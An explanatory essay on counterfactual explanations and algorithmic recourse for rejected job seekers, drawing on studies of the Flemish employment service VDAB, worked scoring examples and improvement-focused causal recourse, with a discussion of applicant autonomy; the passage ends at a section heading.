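# Counterfactual explanations for job seekers: skill suggestions as recourse, and what they do to autonomy

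## What a counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant

A counterfactual explanation states a smallest set of changes to a person's data that would have changed a model's decision about that person. Computer scientists and lawyers took up the idea in the 2010s to explain automated decisions without revealing the software behind them. In hiring, the changes are usually to the person's skills. De Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability*, imagine a candidate whom a model rates unsuitable for a data science post. The explanation is that the model would rate the candidate suitable if their skills included cloud computing and the programming language Python. A job seeker may be able to benefit from acting on such an explanation, but it may also push her towards one route among several, or leave her believing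 that she was responsible for the rejection.

### Models between job seekers and jobs

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. Job seekers first encounter it in sourcing, where recommendation software ranks vacancies for each job seeker and candidates for each vacancy. In screening, the employer narrows a large pool of applicants to a number that staff can interview. The software may read CVs, question applicants through a chatbot, rate recorded video answers or score how applicants play games. A screening model is software that scores or sorts applicants in this way, before or instead of a human reader.

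Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how automated screening usually works in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The system searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score or a rank. If the score falls below a threshold, the system may reject the application before any recruiter sees it. Outsiders seldom get to observe such thresholds in use, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, covering 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applications were scored from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average 41.8% of applications fell below 0.5, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider them further.

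Public employment services, the state bodies that register job seekers and help them find work, also use models. According to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*, half of the services in OECD countries use AI, most commonly to match people with vacancies. They also use it for profiling, which the World Bank's *AI in public employment services* describes as using a model to assess what help a job seeker needs. The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* cites a European Commission release in which 63% of European services reported using AI for profiling. An unfavourable result here may be a low score for employability (a person's ability to get, keep and change work) rather than a rejection.

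Many applicants never learn why they were rejected. Survale's *2025 Candidate Experience (CandE) Benchmark Research*, which draws on more than 66,000 candidate surveys, found that 56% of candidates received no feedback after being rejected during screening and interviewing, and only 6% received feedback on assessment or test results. The employers in the survey chose to join a benchmark that gives awards for treating candidates well, so feedback may be rarer among employers in general. Some applicants do not even receive a rejection. The testing company Criteria found that employers had "ghosted" (stopped replying to) 53% of job seekers within the past year, up from 38% in 2024, according to Fortune's *Job seekers aren't imagining things* (2026).

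Recruiters may have no reasons to give a rejected applicant. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and found little or no explanation of how either one turned a CV into a score. Identical CVs also received different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. This is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, which assume that a model gives the same answer to the same data. If the score varies from one attempt to the next, nobody can say what would have happened if the applicant had listed Python.

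### Finding the smallest change

David Martens and Foster Provost introduced counterfactual explanations for classification decisions in 2014, in work on sorting documents. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) gives their definition. To explain a document's classification, they looked for a minimal set of words whose removal would change the class. The set had to be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its words would not change the class. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) then made the idea popular among lawyers as well as engineers in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their lending example, a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

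For a rejected applicant, the search usually goes through what is absent, looking for skills whose addition would change the decision. Written as an optimisation problem, it is:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ R(x)

Here x is the applicant's data as the model receives it, for instance a row of ones and zeros for skills present and absent, and x′ is an altered version of that row. The function h is the model's decision, 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, so a rejected applicant has h(x) = 0. R(x) is the set of altered profiles that the applicant could actually reach. The function cost(x, x′) assigns a non-negative number to the change from x to x′. The solution is the profile x′ in R(x) with h(x′) = 1 for which cost(x, x′) is lowest.

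A counterfactual explanation in the broad sense may include a change that nobody can make. Adding the condition x′ ∈ R(x) limits the result to recourse, which is a set of changes that the person can make and that would reverse an unfavourable decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) works out this stricter version for models that add up weighted inputs. An actionable feature is an input that the person can change by acting, such as a skill. Age and place of birth are immutable. Some inputs can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. If no permitted change leads to a favourable decision, the problem has no solution, which proves that the model offers this person no recourse.

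An employer's or vendor's rules can also temporarily prevent an applicant from changing an input. Bommasani and colleagues describe how pymetrics kept an applicant's game results on file and reused them for any further application within 330 days. Someone with poor results therefore could not improve them for most of a year.

The cost function is harder to get right than the formula suggests. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (2023) defines cost as the effort an action requires. That is surely the right idea, but a model's data contain no record of effort. Wachter and colleagues use a distance they can compute from the data alone. They divide the change in each feature by a measure of how widely that feature varies in the population, then add up the results. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object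 that such a scale is somewhat arbitrary for the person who has to act. In their credit examples, one lender's data might make an extra year in a job equal to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equal to $10,000. Neither figure reflects what the borrower would have to do, and the effort differs from one borrower to the next.

Even a well-chosen target doesn't tell an applicant how to reach it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), a paper on credit, reports the argument that counterfactual explanations lack these directions, and that good directions require knowledge of cause and effect. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who needs a higher income and gets it by changing jobs. The move resets her length of employment, which the lender's model also counts, so she is rejected again. A job seeker who leaves work for a full-time course could have the same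 problem if a screening model penalises gaps in employment.

An employer has usually filled the post by the time a rejected applicant has learnt a new skill, whereas a lender that refused a loan in March is usually still lending in September. Recourse for job seekers therefore has to help them get a later job, often with a different employer that uses a different model.

### The analyst example

In an invented case, an employer hiring a data analyst screens CVs with a model that adds up points: 4 for Python, 3 for SQL (a language for querying databases), 2 for Dutch, 2 for project management and 1 for Excel. The pass mark is 8. One applicant lists Excel and project management, scores 3 and is rejected.

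| Skills added | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 | Rejected |
| SQL | 6 | Rejected |
| Dutch | 5 | Rejected |
| Python and SQL | 10 | Invited |
| Python and Dutch | 9 | Invited |
| SQL and Dutch | 8 | Invited |
| Python, SQL and Dutch | 12 | Invited |

Listing any two of the three skills would have earned the applicant an invitation, but listing only one would not, so each pair is irreducible. Listing all three would also have worked, but that set doesn't count as a counterfactual explanation because it includes a skill the applicant didn't need. The applicant therefore has three correct explanations, one for each pair, such as "Had you listed Python and SQL, you would have been invited."

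Someone has to choose which of the three pairs she hears about, because the model's scores alone don't determine the choice. All three pairs add the same number of skills, but SQL and Dutch add the fewest points, 5. A greedy search, which always adds the most valuable skill first, arrives at Python and SQL (SEDC is one such procedure). A cautious adviser might also prefer Python and SQL because that pair clears the mark by two points, while SQL and Dutch only just reach it and would fall short if the next employer set the mark at 9.

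Comparing hours of study gives yet another answer, which varies from person to person. Suppose that a beginner needs 200 hours to learn Python, 80 for SQL and 600 for Dutch. Python and SQL together then take 280 hours, while SQL and Dutch take 680. But an applicant who grew up speaking Dutch and needs only 20 hours to get a certificate can complete SQL and Dutch in 100. The best advice for her is the second-worst for the beginner, although the model cannot distinguish between them because their CVs are identical.

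One remedy is to show all the options. Ustun and colleagues propose a list called a flipset, in which each row gives one combination of changes that would reverse the decision. In the analyst example, the list would have three rows, and the applicant could choose among them for herself. But the list grows long when the model includes hundreds of skills. Each row also reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist this to protect their intellectual property.

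### To understand, to contest, to change the outcome

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explanations: to help the person affected by a decision understand why it was made, contest it if it is wrong, and see what she could change to get a different result in future under the current model. One explanation can serve all three aims, but the best explanation for one is often poor for another.

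Suppose the rejected analyst wrote her CV in Dutch and listed PostgreSQL, a widely used SQL database, but the software recognised neither skill. Her true score was 8, so she should have had an interview. If the employer sends her the explanation with SQL and Dutch, she will see at once that the software misread her CV. If it sends her the one with Python and SQL, she may notice only that the software missed her SQL, or she may sign up for a Python course she does not need. Checking the data for mistakes is one of the uses Wachter and colleagues originally intended for counterfactuals.

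Recourse therefore differs from contesting a decision. A person who takes up recourse accepts the decision and the model behind it, and has to change herself or her CV. This may make her acceptable to the model without making her better at the job, since listing Python without learning it would produce the same score. A person who contests a decision argues that it was wrong on the facts or on the criteria, and the employer has to look again. In Britain, the ICO advises that applicants have a right to contest a decision that no real person took part in and to ask for human review. But Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator found employers do not consistently ensure that candidates can challenge decisions.

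A counterfactual explanation can give an applicant grounds to challenge a decision even when it offers no recourse. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on American law school data to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For one Black student, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with an exam score of 33.5. No student can act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that does not mention race does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

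The search for easy changes makes this blind spot worse. Writing about credit, Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around what is easiest to change may conceal that a decision hinged on characteristics nobody can change, and may mislead people into thinking they controlled the outcome. Suppose the model in the analyst example also deducts two points for a past career break, which this applicant has. She now starts from 1 point, and Python and SQL still bring her to 8. The sentence about Python and SQL is still true, but it doesn't mention the deduction for the career break, which she might well want to dispute.

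### Importance scores and reason codes

Other kinds of explanation rank the factors in a decision but don't identify what would reverse it. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one person's data and uses the simple model to give each feature a weight. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and assigns each feature a share of it.

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes feature-importance methods, which explain a predicted score, from counterfactuals, which explain a decision. In its hiring illustration, adding Python to the CV would have brought an interview, even though Python is below other features in the SHAP ranking. In the analyst example, by contrast, Python is worth the most points, so a ranking by points would put it at the top of what the applicant lacks. Yet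 she could study it for 200 hours, reach a score of 7 and be rejected again. A ranking without the pass mark is therefore weak guidance for someone deciding what to learn, though it can still help an auditor who wants to know which features the model weighs.

Reason codes, which are older than either method, rank the factors that counted most in a decision, with no instruction on what to change. American credit law has long required lenders to give rejected borrowers such reasons, in practice no more than four. As Barocas and colleagues point out, the official guidance lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. One way the guidance suggests to pick the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

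That method gives yet another answer for the analyst post. Suppose that half of the applicants at or just above the pass mark list Python and nine in ten list SQL. They then average 2 points for Python and 2.7 for SQL. The rejected applicant has zero for both, so SQL comes first on her list, although Python carries more points. She would read "database skills" and perhaps "programming skills", but would not learn that either skill alone would leave her below the mark.

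Barocas and colleagues see reason codes and counterfactuals as serving different purposes. Reason codes justify the decision, on the view that a person deserves to know what counted against her, whether or not she can change it. A counterfactual offers practical guidance, and it can leave out something that counted heavily against her if another change would be enough to alter the outcome. In the variant with the career break, a list of reasons might well include the break. The reasons would be more useful to an applicant who wants to object, while a counterfactual that fits her circumstances would help her more in planning her next six months.

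### What autonomy requires

Autonomy here means a person's ability to shape her working life by her own aims, which requires real options, relevant information and freedom from manipulation. The analyst nominally has three options, but a pair that takes 800 hours is unrealistic if she must earn a wage next month. If she hears of only one pair, she lacks information that would have changed her plans. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that offering several diverse counterfactuals can give the user more autonomy. An employer can also manipulate applicants by choosing which suggestions to leave out. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that could pick the explanation leading to the most profitable interest rate, and an employer short of programmers could likewise steer every rejected applicant towards Python, regardless of her own aims. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy depends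 more on being able to act or on understanding what happened, but on either view it matters who selects the suggestions and for whose benefit. Even a well-meaning employer would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to pick the pair that suits her, and, as Barocas and colleagues argue about lenders, collecting such facts takes away some of the autonomy that the explanation was supposed to restore.

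## The Flemish employment service: computing which skills are missing

An applicant can work through the analyst example by hand because the model counts only five skills. A public employment service has to search among thousands of skills on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people. Two University of Antwerp studies tried counterfactual explanations on data of that size from VDAB, the employment service of Flanders in northern Belgium. VDAB had 224,630 Flemish residents without work on its register at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. The studies showed that a computer can find a short list of missing skills in seconds or minutes, but they did not establish whether people who learn those skills get jobs.

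### Two models of employability

*Counterfactual Explanations for Employment Services* (Mazzine, Goethals and colleagues, 2021) used more than 12 million job listings and 3.5 million résumés. The data had no labels showing which job seekers were suitable for which vacancies, so the researchers could not train a model on past cases. Instead, they built one that scores how similar the skills in a résumé are to those in a vacancy, giving each skill a weight based on its popularity. They then drew 1,000 résumés at random and searched for changes that would turn "not employable" into "employable". The search took 1.02 seconds on average, and the average explanation had 2.48 changes. In one illustration, a business graduate would become suitable for a business analyst post by adding Excel and Tableau, a charting program. Mazzine and colleagues caution that, for confidentiality, their illustrations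 do not necessarily come from the VDAB data.

In 2023, the same four researchers (de Oliveira and colleagues) moved from single vacancies to the whole labour market. Their dataset has 1,396,179 rows and about 5,000 columns, one for each skill, a term that here covers 4,450 competences, 500 courses of study and 50 languages. Each cell contains a one if the skill is present and a zero if it is absent, and the average row has 11.04 skills. Each row also has a "job reach", the number of jobs that its set of skills partly or fully satisfies. The paper does not specify how many of a job's requirements a person must meet for the job to count as partly satisfied.

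The researchers trained two CatBoost models to predict job reach from the skills, one for all jobs and another for jobs that require a degree in information technology (IT). CatBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. On data held back for testing, the typical error was 1,899 jobs for the all-jobs model and 249 for the IT model.

A counterfactual explanation needs a decision to reverse, so the researchers turned the predicted number into a yes or no. They called job reach high if it was above the group's 90th percentile. The printed thresholds are 29,559 for all jobs and 164,150 for IT jobs. These figures look wrong, since the narrower group has the higher threshold but the smaller error. If the thresholds were swapped, the error would be 1.2% of the threshold for all jobs and 0.8% for IT jobs, instead of 6.4% and 0.15%. A printing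 mix-up is therefore a plausible explanation, and it would leave the study's other results intact. De Oliveira and colleagues posted the paper in May 2023 and had not revised it by June 2024.

It is also unclear whose skills the rows describe. The paper presents a row as the requirements of a position, but later refers to a sample of rows as CVs. An employer's requirements may differ a good deal from a job seeker's skills, so the results may not apply to the people VDAB advises.

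### How SEDC finds the skills

Both studies used SEDC, the search procedure that Martens and Provost had developed for documents. This greedy best-first search tests each change on its own, keeps the one that brings the score closest to the favourable decision, and then tests which changes can be added to it.

In the analyst example, the applicant has 3 points and needs 8. SEDC first adds each missing skill on its own, which gives a total of 7 points with Python, 6 with SQL and 5 with Dutch. None is enough, so the search keeps Python, which comes closest. It then tests Python with SQL, which gives 10, and Python with Dutch, which gives 9. Both pairs pass, and the search returns Python and SQL because that pair scores higher. It stops after these five tests without trying SQL with Dutch, the pair that best suits an applicant who grew up speaking Dutch.

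The shortcut is hard to avoid with 5,000 skills. A person with 11 skills lacks 4,989, so four rounds of SEDC take about 20,000 tests, while testing every set of four would take almost 26 trillion. In the 2023 study, SEDC took 56 seconds on average on a laptop processor, and never more than 89. The explanations had 3.33 changes on average.

A greedy search can also recommend a skill that the applicant does not need. Suppose that in a different employer's model, SQL or Dutch alone adds no points, but having both is enough for an invitation. The search would begin with Python if Python raised the score at all, then add SQL and Dutch and return all three skills. Retesting the set with each skill left out in turn would show that Python was unnecessary.

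### Skills to add and skills to remove

The search adds skills to a profile that falls short in order to answer "What should I learn?" It can also answer "Why was I recommended this job?" by removing skills from a profile that passes until the recommendation disappears. Suppose the analyst has learnt Python and SQL and now has 10 points. Removing Python would leave her with 6 and removing SQL would leave her with 7, both too few to pass, so each skill is an explanation by itself. She could lose either Excel or project management and still pass, but losing both would also leave her with 7.

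A removal explanation gives the job seeker some control over what she is offered, though no advice on what to learn. Mazzine and colleagues suggest that she could use it to find out which skill to delete to stop getting a certain kind of recommendation. This works only if skills were the reason for the recommendation. According to the technology magazine Computable, VDAB's job recommender, Talent API, also uses visitors' browsing behaviour. If a vacancy appeared because she had clicked on similar ones, a search through her skills could give her the wrong reason.

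Removing skills can also help someone the model has rated unsuitable. In another of Mazzine and colleagues' illustrations, a résumé becomes suitable for a job, for example in IT, once carpentry and sewing are removed. A similarity score can have this effect because every skill on the résumé that isn't in the vacancy makes the two lists less alike. A carpenter retraining for IT would then score higher if she left carpentry off her résumé.

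### Fewer changes than a ranking needs

De Oliveira and colleagues compared SEDC with the rankings LIME and SHAP produce. They took profiles with an unfavourable prediction, changed the features each method put first, and counted how often the prediction became favourable.

| Features changed | SEDC | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Two | 20.5% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Three | 40.2% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
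| Four | 97.6% | 25.0% | 6.6% |
| Five | 100% | 27.2% | 6.7% |

With at most four changes, SEDC reversed 97.6% of the predictions, SHAP 25.0% and LIME 6.6%. SEDC was bound to do best because it is the only one of the three that searches for changes that reverse the decision. The gap still matters to job seekers who have to pay for courses, because someone who worked through the first four items in a SHAP ranking would remain below the threshold in three cases out of four.

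The SEDC column also shows that most profiles (57.4%) needed exactly four changes, and only 9.1% needed one. Each change counts the same, although the 5,000 features include master's degrees and foreign languages as well as single computer programs, so an explanation with two changes could take a month or six years to carry out.

### What a favourable prediction is worth

In all these results, success means that the model's own output changed. That output estimates job reach, the number of jobs whose requirements a person meets at least in part. Job reach differs from the chance of being hired, because many others may meet the same requirements and employers may prefer one of them. It also doesn't account for whether the person wants the jobs. Dutch might well add more to the analyst's job reach than Python would, because employers all over Flanders ask for it, but most of those extra jobs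 are worthless to her if she only wants to be a data analyst.

De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge some of the risks. They write that following a suggestion may not change the real outcome if the model is unreliable, and that an old suggestion may no longer hold if the model changes. Learning one skill may also affect other features, and they warn that explanations can lead people to trust a faulty model too much. This last risk is serious for an employment service because a job seeker can do little to check a suggestion before spending months on it.

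No job seeker took part in either study. In 2021 the team left validation with users to future work, and the 2023 study was entirely computational. It is therefore unknown whether people would understand the suggestions, want to follow them, complete the courses or find work afterwards.

### Choosing courses for a whole population

The Antwerp team also proposed that an employment service compute counterfactuals for everyone in a group, count which missing skills come up most often, and offer courses in those. De Oliveira and colleagues compared this with the more obvious method of teaching the skills that employers request most. They took profiles with an IT-related degree, added the same top skills from one list or the other to every profile, and counted how many moved into the high-reach class.

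| Skills taught to everyone | Most requested by employers | Most frequent in counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 78.4% |
| 10 | 48.0% | 98.3% |

The difference probably arises because many people already have the skills that employers request most. Every vacancy for analysts may ask for Excel, but an Excel course would not help the applicant in the analyst example. Counterfactuals start from what each person lacks, which is an advantage for someone planning a course catalogue.

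The size of the advantage is less certain, because the same model was used both to select the skills and to evaluate the result. With the employers' list, teaching a third skill lowered the success rate from 3.5% to 3.2%. An additional skill cannot reduce the number of jobs a person qualifies for, so the drop probably comes from errors in the model's predictions.

A larger problem is that the threshold marks off the top tenth of the group. In the computation, adding the same ten skills lifts 98.3% of the profiles below the threshold above it. In a real labour market, the number of vacancies would stay much the same, and the people who had learned these skills would compete with one another for them. Job reach does not account for this competition, but some of VDAB's simpler tools do. VDAB's *Arbeidsmarkttools* (2022), a guide for counsellors, describes an indicator of the number of available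 job seekers per open vacancy in an occupation.

VDAB already directs its training towards jobs that employers struggle to fill. It reports that 93% of the vocational courses job seekers took in 2025 led towards a shortage occupation, up from 89% the year before, and that lorry driving attracted the most trainees. A course list built from counterfactuals would therefore change the criterion VDAB already uses to steer job seekers, from occupations with too few applicants to skills that open up the most jobs. Neither criterion takes into account what trainees want to do.

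Adding up the suggestions also assumes that job seekers are the ones who should change. The method can equally be applied to employers. Dossche, Vansteenkiste and Baesens used the Flemish service's vacancy data to predict which vacancies would be hard to fill, and combined counterfactuals with SHAP to advise on recruitment strategy. For instance, an employer could drop a degree requirement from an advertisement if the work does not require the degree, so that job seekers would not have to take a course.

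### Several suggestions instead of one

De Oliveira and colleagues recommend diverse suggestions for individual advice and point to DiCE as a way to produce them. DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, generates a set of counterfactuals and favours sets whose members differ from one another. De Oliveira and colleagues also propose letting the user take part in the search, for instance by rejecting suggestions until an acceptable one appears. They tested neither idea in their study.

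Taking part would help the applicant in the analyst example. If she refuses to learn Python, the search has to start from SQL and ends with SQL and Dutch. A beginner would then see that refusing Python raises the study time from 280 hours to 680. If she rules out Dutch as well, the search fails, and she knows that this model offers no route she is willing to take.

With 5,000 features, however, no one can state a preference about each, and de Oliveira and colleagues concede that setting such limits by hand may be impractical. Some methods estimate what is feasible from the data. FACE, for example, searches for a path through regions that contain many other people's profiles. Job seekers then don't have to answer a long list of questions, but the method favours careers that are already common and may rule out unusual plans.

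The suggestions may also differ only superficially. Two suggestions can differ in every column of the data and still lead to the same sort of programming job. All of them also serve a goal that someone else has set, which in the 2023 study was to fit as many jobs as possible. A person who would rather have a good chance at one job near home can choose only among ways to fit more jobs.

### What employment services use now

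VDAB tells job seekers which skills they lack, but the descriptions it has published do not mention counterfactual explanations. In an interview for Atos' *Dataregisseur op de arbeidsmarkt*, Wim Adriaens, then head of VDAB, described AI tools launched in September 2020. They show a person how far she is from a sector such as care, which useful competences she already has and which she lacks. VDAB planned to add suggestions for training. The city of Ghent's slides, *Digitale klas Oriënterende Tools*, describe Jobbereik ("job reach"), a related VDAB test from 2021 that suggested occupations based on a person's competences. In the slides, the city told counsellors to treat the results as a first indication and discuss them with the client, because the individual vacancy determines which competences matter.

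These tools rely on a shared vocabulary. *Inspiring skills matching policy* (Verachtert and De Keersmaecker, 2023) presents VDAB's Competent 2.0, a database of about 600 occupations and 4,000 skills, and describes skills gap analyses that link a person's profile to training and jobs. In its simplest form, such an analysis compares the person's skills with those listed for an occupation and reports which are missing. For the analyst post it would return Python, SQL and Dutch, one more skill than she needs. A counterfactual would be shorter, but it depends on one model and one pass mark. The longer list is easier to check and stays useful when the next employer uses different software. The job seeker can also choose the occupation before the software computes what she lacks.

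VDAB handles soft skills such as teamwork differently. In a test that VDAB (2024) presented to its partner organisations, people rate themselves on four to seven statements per skill. The test gives them scores out of five, tips and a link to suggested courses, and prompts them to add their soft skills to their VDAB file. The soft skills in the file are therefore self-assessed, which makes them weak evidence for an employer or a matching model.

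Since June 2025 job seekers have also been able to mark occupations in their online profile as ones they want to do, learn, explore or not do. According to VDAB, someone with a disability, for instance, can exclude jobs that are out of reach and get more relevant suggestions. This resembles the interactive choice the Antwerp team proposed, but job seekers mark whole occupations, so they can express their aims in a few clicks. VDAB may have to postpone further experiments because it faces budget cuts and plans to drop projects aimed mainly at innovation unless they are strictly necessary.

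Other countries have similar tools. In the 2023 survey reported in the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, 59% of public employment services had tools that measure a job seeker's distance from occupations and identify gaps in competences. Canada's Job Transition Tool uses a database of more than 900 occupations to calculate how long it would take to move from one to another, given the education and training available. That estimate reflects how much effort a suggestion requires better than the number of skills does. Spain's SEND@ tool uses data on past job seekers to show counsellors which changes of occupation could improve a client's employability.

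How freely a job seeker can turn down a suggestion depends on the counsellor and the benefit rules as well as on the software. In its guide, VDAB advises counsellors that local vacancy figures can help them persuade a client who wants to work close to home to consider other occupations, or a client set on one occupation to search further away. Adriaens told Atos that citizens should decide what happens with their career data, but added that the framework changes once a person becomes a job seeker, because VDAB then uses data to get people on benefits into work. Under a federal reform, almost 28,000 Flemish job seekers were due to lose their unemployment benefit in the first half of 2026. Someone in that position may find it hard to refuse a course that VDAB recommends, even if it leads to work she does not want.

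## Learning the skill or only listing it: recourse that improves the applicant

The Flemish studies counted a suggestion as successful when it changed the model's output. A job seeker who spends six months on a course also wants to be able to do the work afterwards, and she can't tell from the output whether she will be. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision becomes favourable, from improvement, a favourable change in what the model is meant to predict. In hiring, that is whether the person can do the job. Their method searches for actions that lead to improvement and calculates how likely the model is to accept someone who has taken them.

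### Words that go with ability

Knowing SQL helps an analyst do her job, and people who know it usually list it, so the word "SQL" on a CV predicts ability. But adding the word without learning SQL doesn't improve the applicant's ability. König and colleagues make the same point about CV keywords in general. Their main example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, which hide the symptom without treating the infection, whereas a vaccination would lower the risk of infection.

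Computer scientists call the cough-drop strategy gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015) applies the term to methods that give people an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as changing the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as changing both. By this later definition, an applicant games the model if she lists a skill she lacks, or if she has a language model rewrite her CV because the software scores such CVs higher.

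### Two applicants for the analyst post

Suppose two applicants for the post in the analyst example both list Python, Excel and project management. Each scores 7 points, one short of the pass mark, and is told, "Had you listed SQL, you would have been invited." One adds SQL to her CV without learning it, while the other spends six months learning it first. When the employer advertises a similar post, both score 10 points and are invited.

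These numbers are invented. Among people with the 7-point profile, 10% can do the job. Adding a word doesn't change that chance, but six months of study raises it to 75%. The employer's old records contain 100 people with the 10-point profile, of whom 80 could do the job. After 200 rejected applicants follow the advice, the employer refits the model to the old and new records together. The refitted model invites people with a given profile only if at least half of them could do the job.

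| | Adds the word | Learns SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's decision | Invited | Invited |
| Chance that she can do the job | 10% | 75% |
| Able people with her profile, if all 200 do the same | 100 of 300 (33%) | 230 of 300 (77%) |
| Refitted model's decision | Rejected | Invited |

In practice some of the 200 would study and others would only edit their CVs. Both groups would have the same profile, so the model would make the same decision about all of them. If fewer than 77 of the 200 learn SQL, the share of able people falls below half and the refitted model rejects everyone with that profile, including the woman who studied for six months and the people who knew SQL all along.

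A better search procedure would not solve this problem, because a counterfactual explanation describes only changes to the data, and both applicants made the same change, from a zero to a one in the SQL column.

### A causal model of programming skill

Telling the two applicants apart requires a model of what causes what. König and colleagues use structural causal models, in which each variable has one equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an unobserved influence, such as talent or luck.

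One of the four models they test is about hiring programmers. Experience and education determine whether someone has senior-level skill. All three then affect her profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, including her number of commits (saved changes to code). The employer sees her experience, education and GitHub profile, but not her skill. The probability that she has senior-level skill is

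P(senior) = σ(−10 + 3E + 4D), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

E is her experience and D is her degree level. Someone with E = 1 and D = 1 has a 5% chance of being senior. Another unit of experience raises that chance to 50%, another degree level raises it to 73%, and both together raise it to 98%. Commits do not appear in the equation, so making more of them leaves the chance at 5%.

### How the method chooses an action

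The user first sets a target for the improvement confidence, which is the probability that the person will be qualified after acting:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

In this formula, a is the action, x is the person's present data and Y = 1 means she is qualified. The notation do(a) means she makes the change herself. Her chances of being qualified may differ from those of people who already had the feature.

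If all the equations are known, the method can calculate γ for one individual. It infers which unobserved influences would explain her present record, applies the change and computes the result. It repeats this many times and takes the share of favourable results as γ. If only the direction of the causal links is known, the method estimates γ for people who resemble her in everything the action cannot affect. In the programming example, where the action is getting a degree, these are people with the same experience, which is where the 73% above comes from.

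The method then looks for the cheapest action that reaches the target:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to γ(a) ≥ target

Unlike the ordinary search for recourse, this one doesn't require the model's decision to change. Only causes of skill can raise γ, so the search never suggests extra commits. With a target of 95%, the programmer with E = 1 and D = 1 needs two steps, such as one of experience and one of education.

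König and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance of acceptance. If the model accepts people whose score is above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance η satisfies

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

The proof relies on a predictor whose average score after the action equals γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so γ is at most η + (1 − η)t, and rearranging gives the limit. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the applicant has at least a 90% chance of acceptance. If the employer raises t to 0.8, the guarantee falls to 75%.

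An ordinary screening model meets the condition for the group version of the method if it predicts as well as the data allow and no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. The individual version needs a special predictor that also uses the applicant's earlier data. König and colleagues recommend telling the applicant the probability and describing the group it applies to, so she can decide whether the effort is worthwhile.

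### What the simulations found

König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, a method by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera that takes account of how features affect one another but still aims at acceptance. They ran each test ten times on 200 simulated people. For programming skill, the average results were:

| Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted after refit on the same data | Cost |
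|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse (95% target) | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse (95% target) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, so everyone was accepted without becoming a better programmer. This is partly because the researchers assumed that gaining one more unit of experience takes as much effort as making 50,000 commits. An employer that checked the quality of the code would make gaming much harder.

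The results after refitting are more worrying for job seekers. The refitted models were trained on the same kind of data and were about as accurate as the original, yet they rejected 24% of the people who had followed a counterfactual explanation. If a job seeker next applies to a different employer, that employer's model may well differ even more from the original.

People can be accepted without improving even when gaming is impossible. In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, which ruled out gaming, but counterfactual explanations still led to improvement for only 41% of people. The search for a counterfactual stops as soon as a person passes the threshold, which here meant roughly an even chance of being qualified. Improvement-focused recourse with a 95% target led to improvement for 95% of people.

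These results all assume that the causal model is correct. König and colleagues acknowledge that such models are rarely available and that the target may be vague, and they give hiring as an example. An employment service would have to work out the causal links among thousands of skills. The target is also a problem in the Flemish data. Job reach is calculated from the skills in a profile, so adding a skill raises it even if the person has not learnt that skill.

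### When one change brings others

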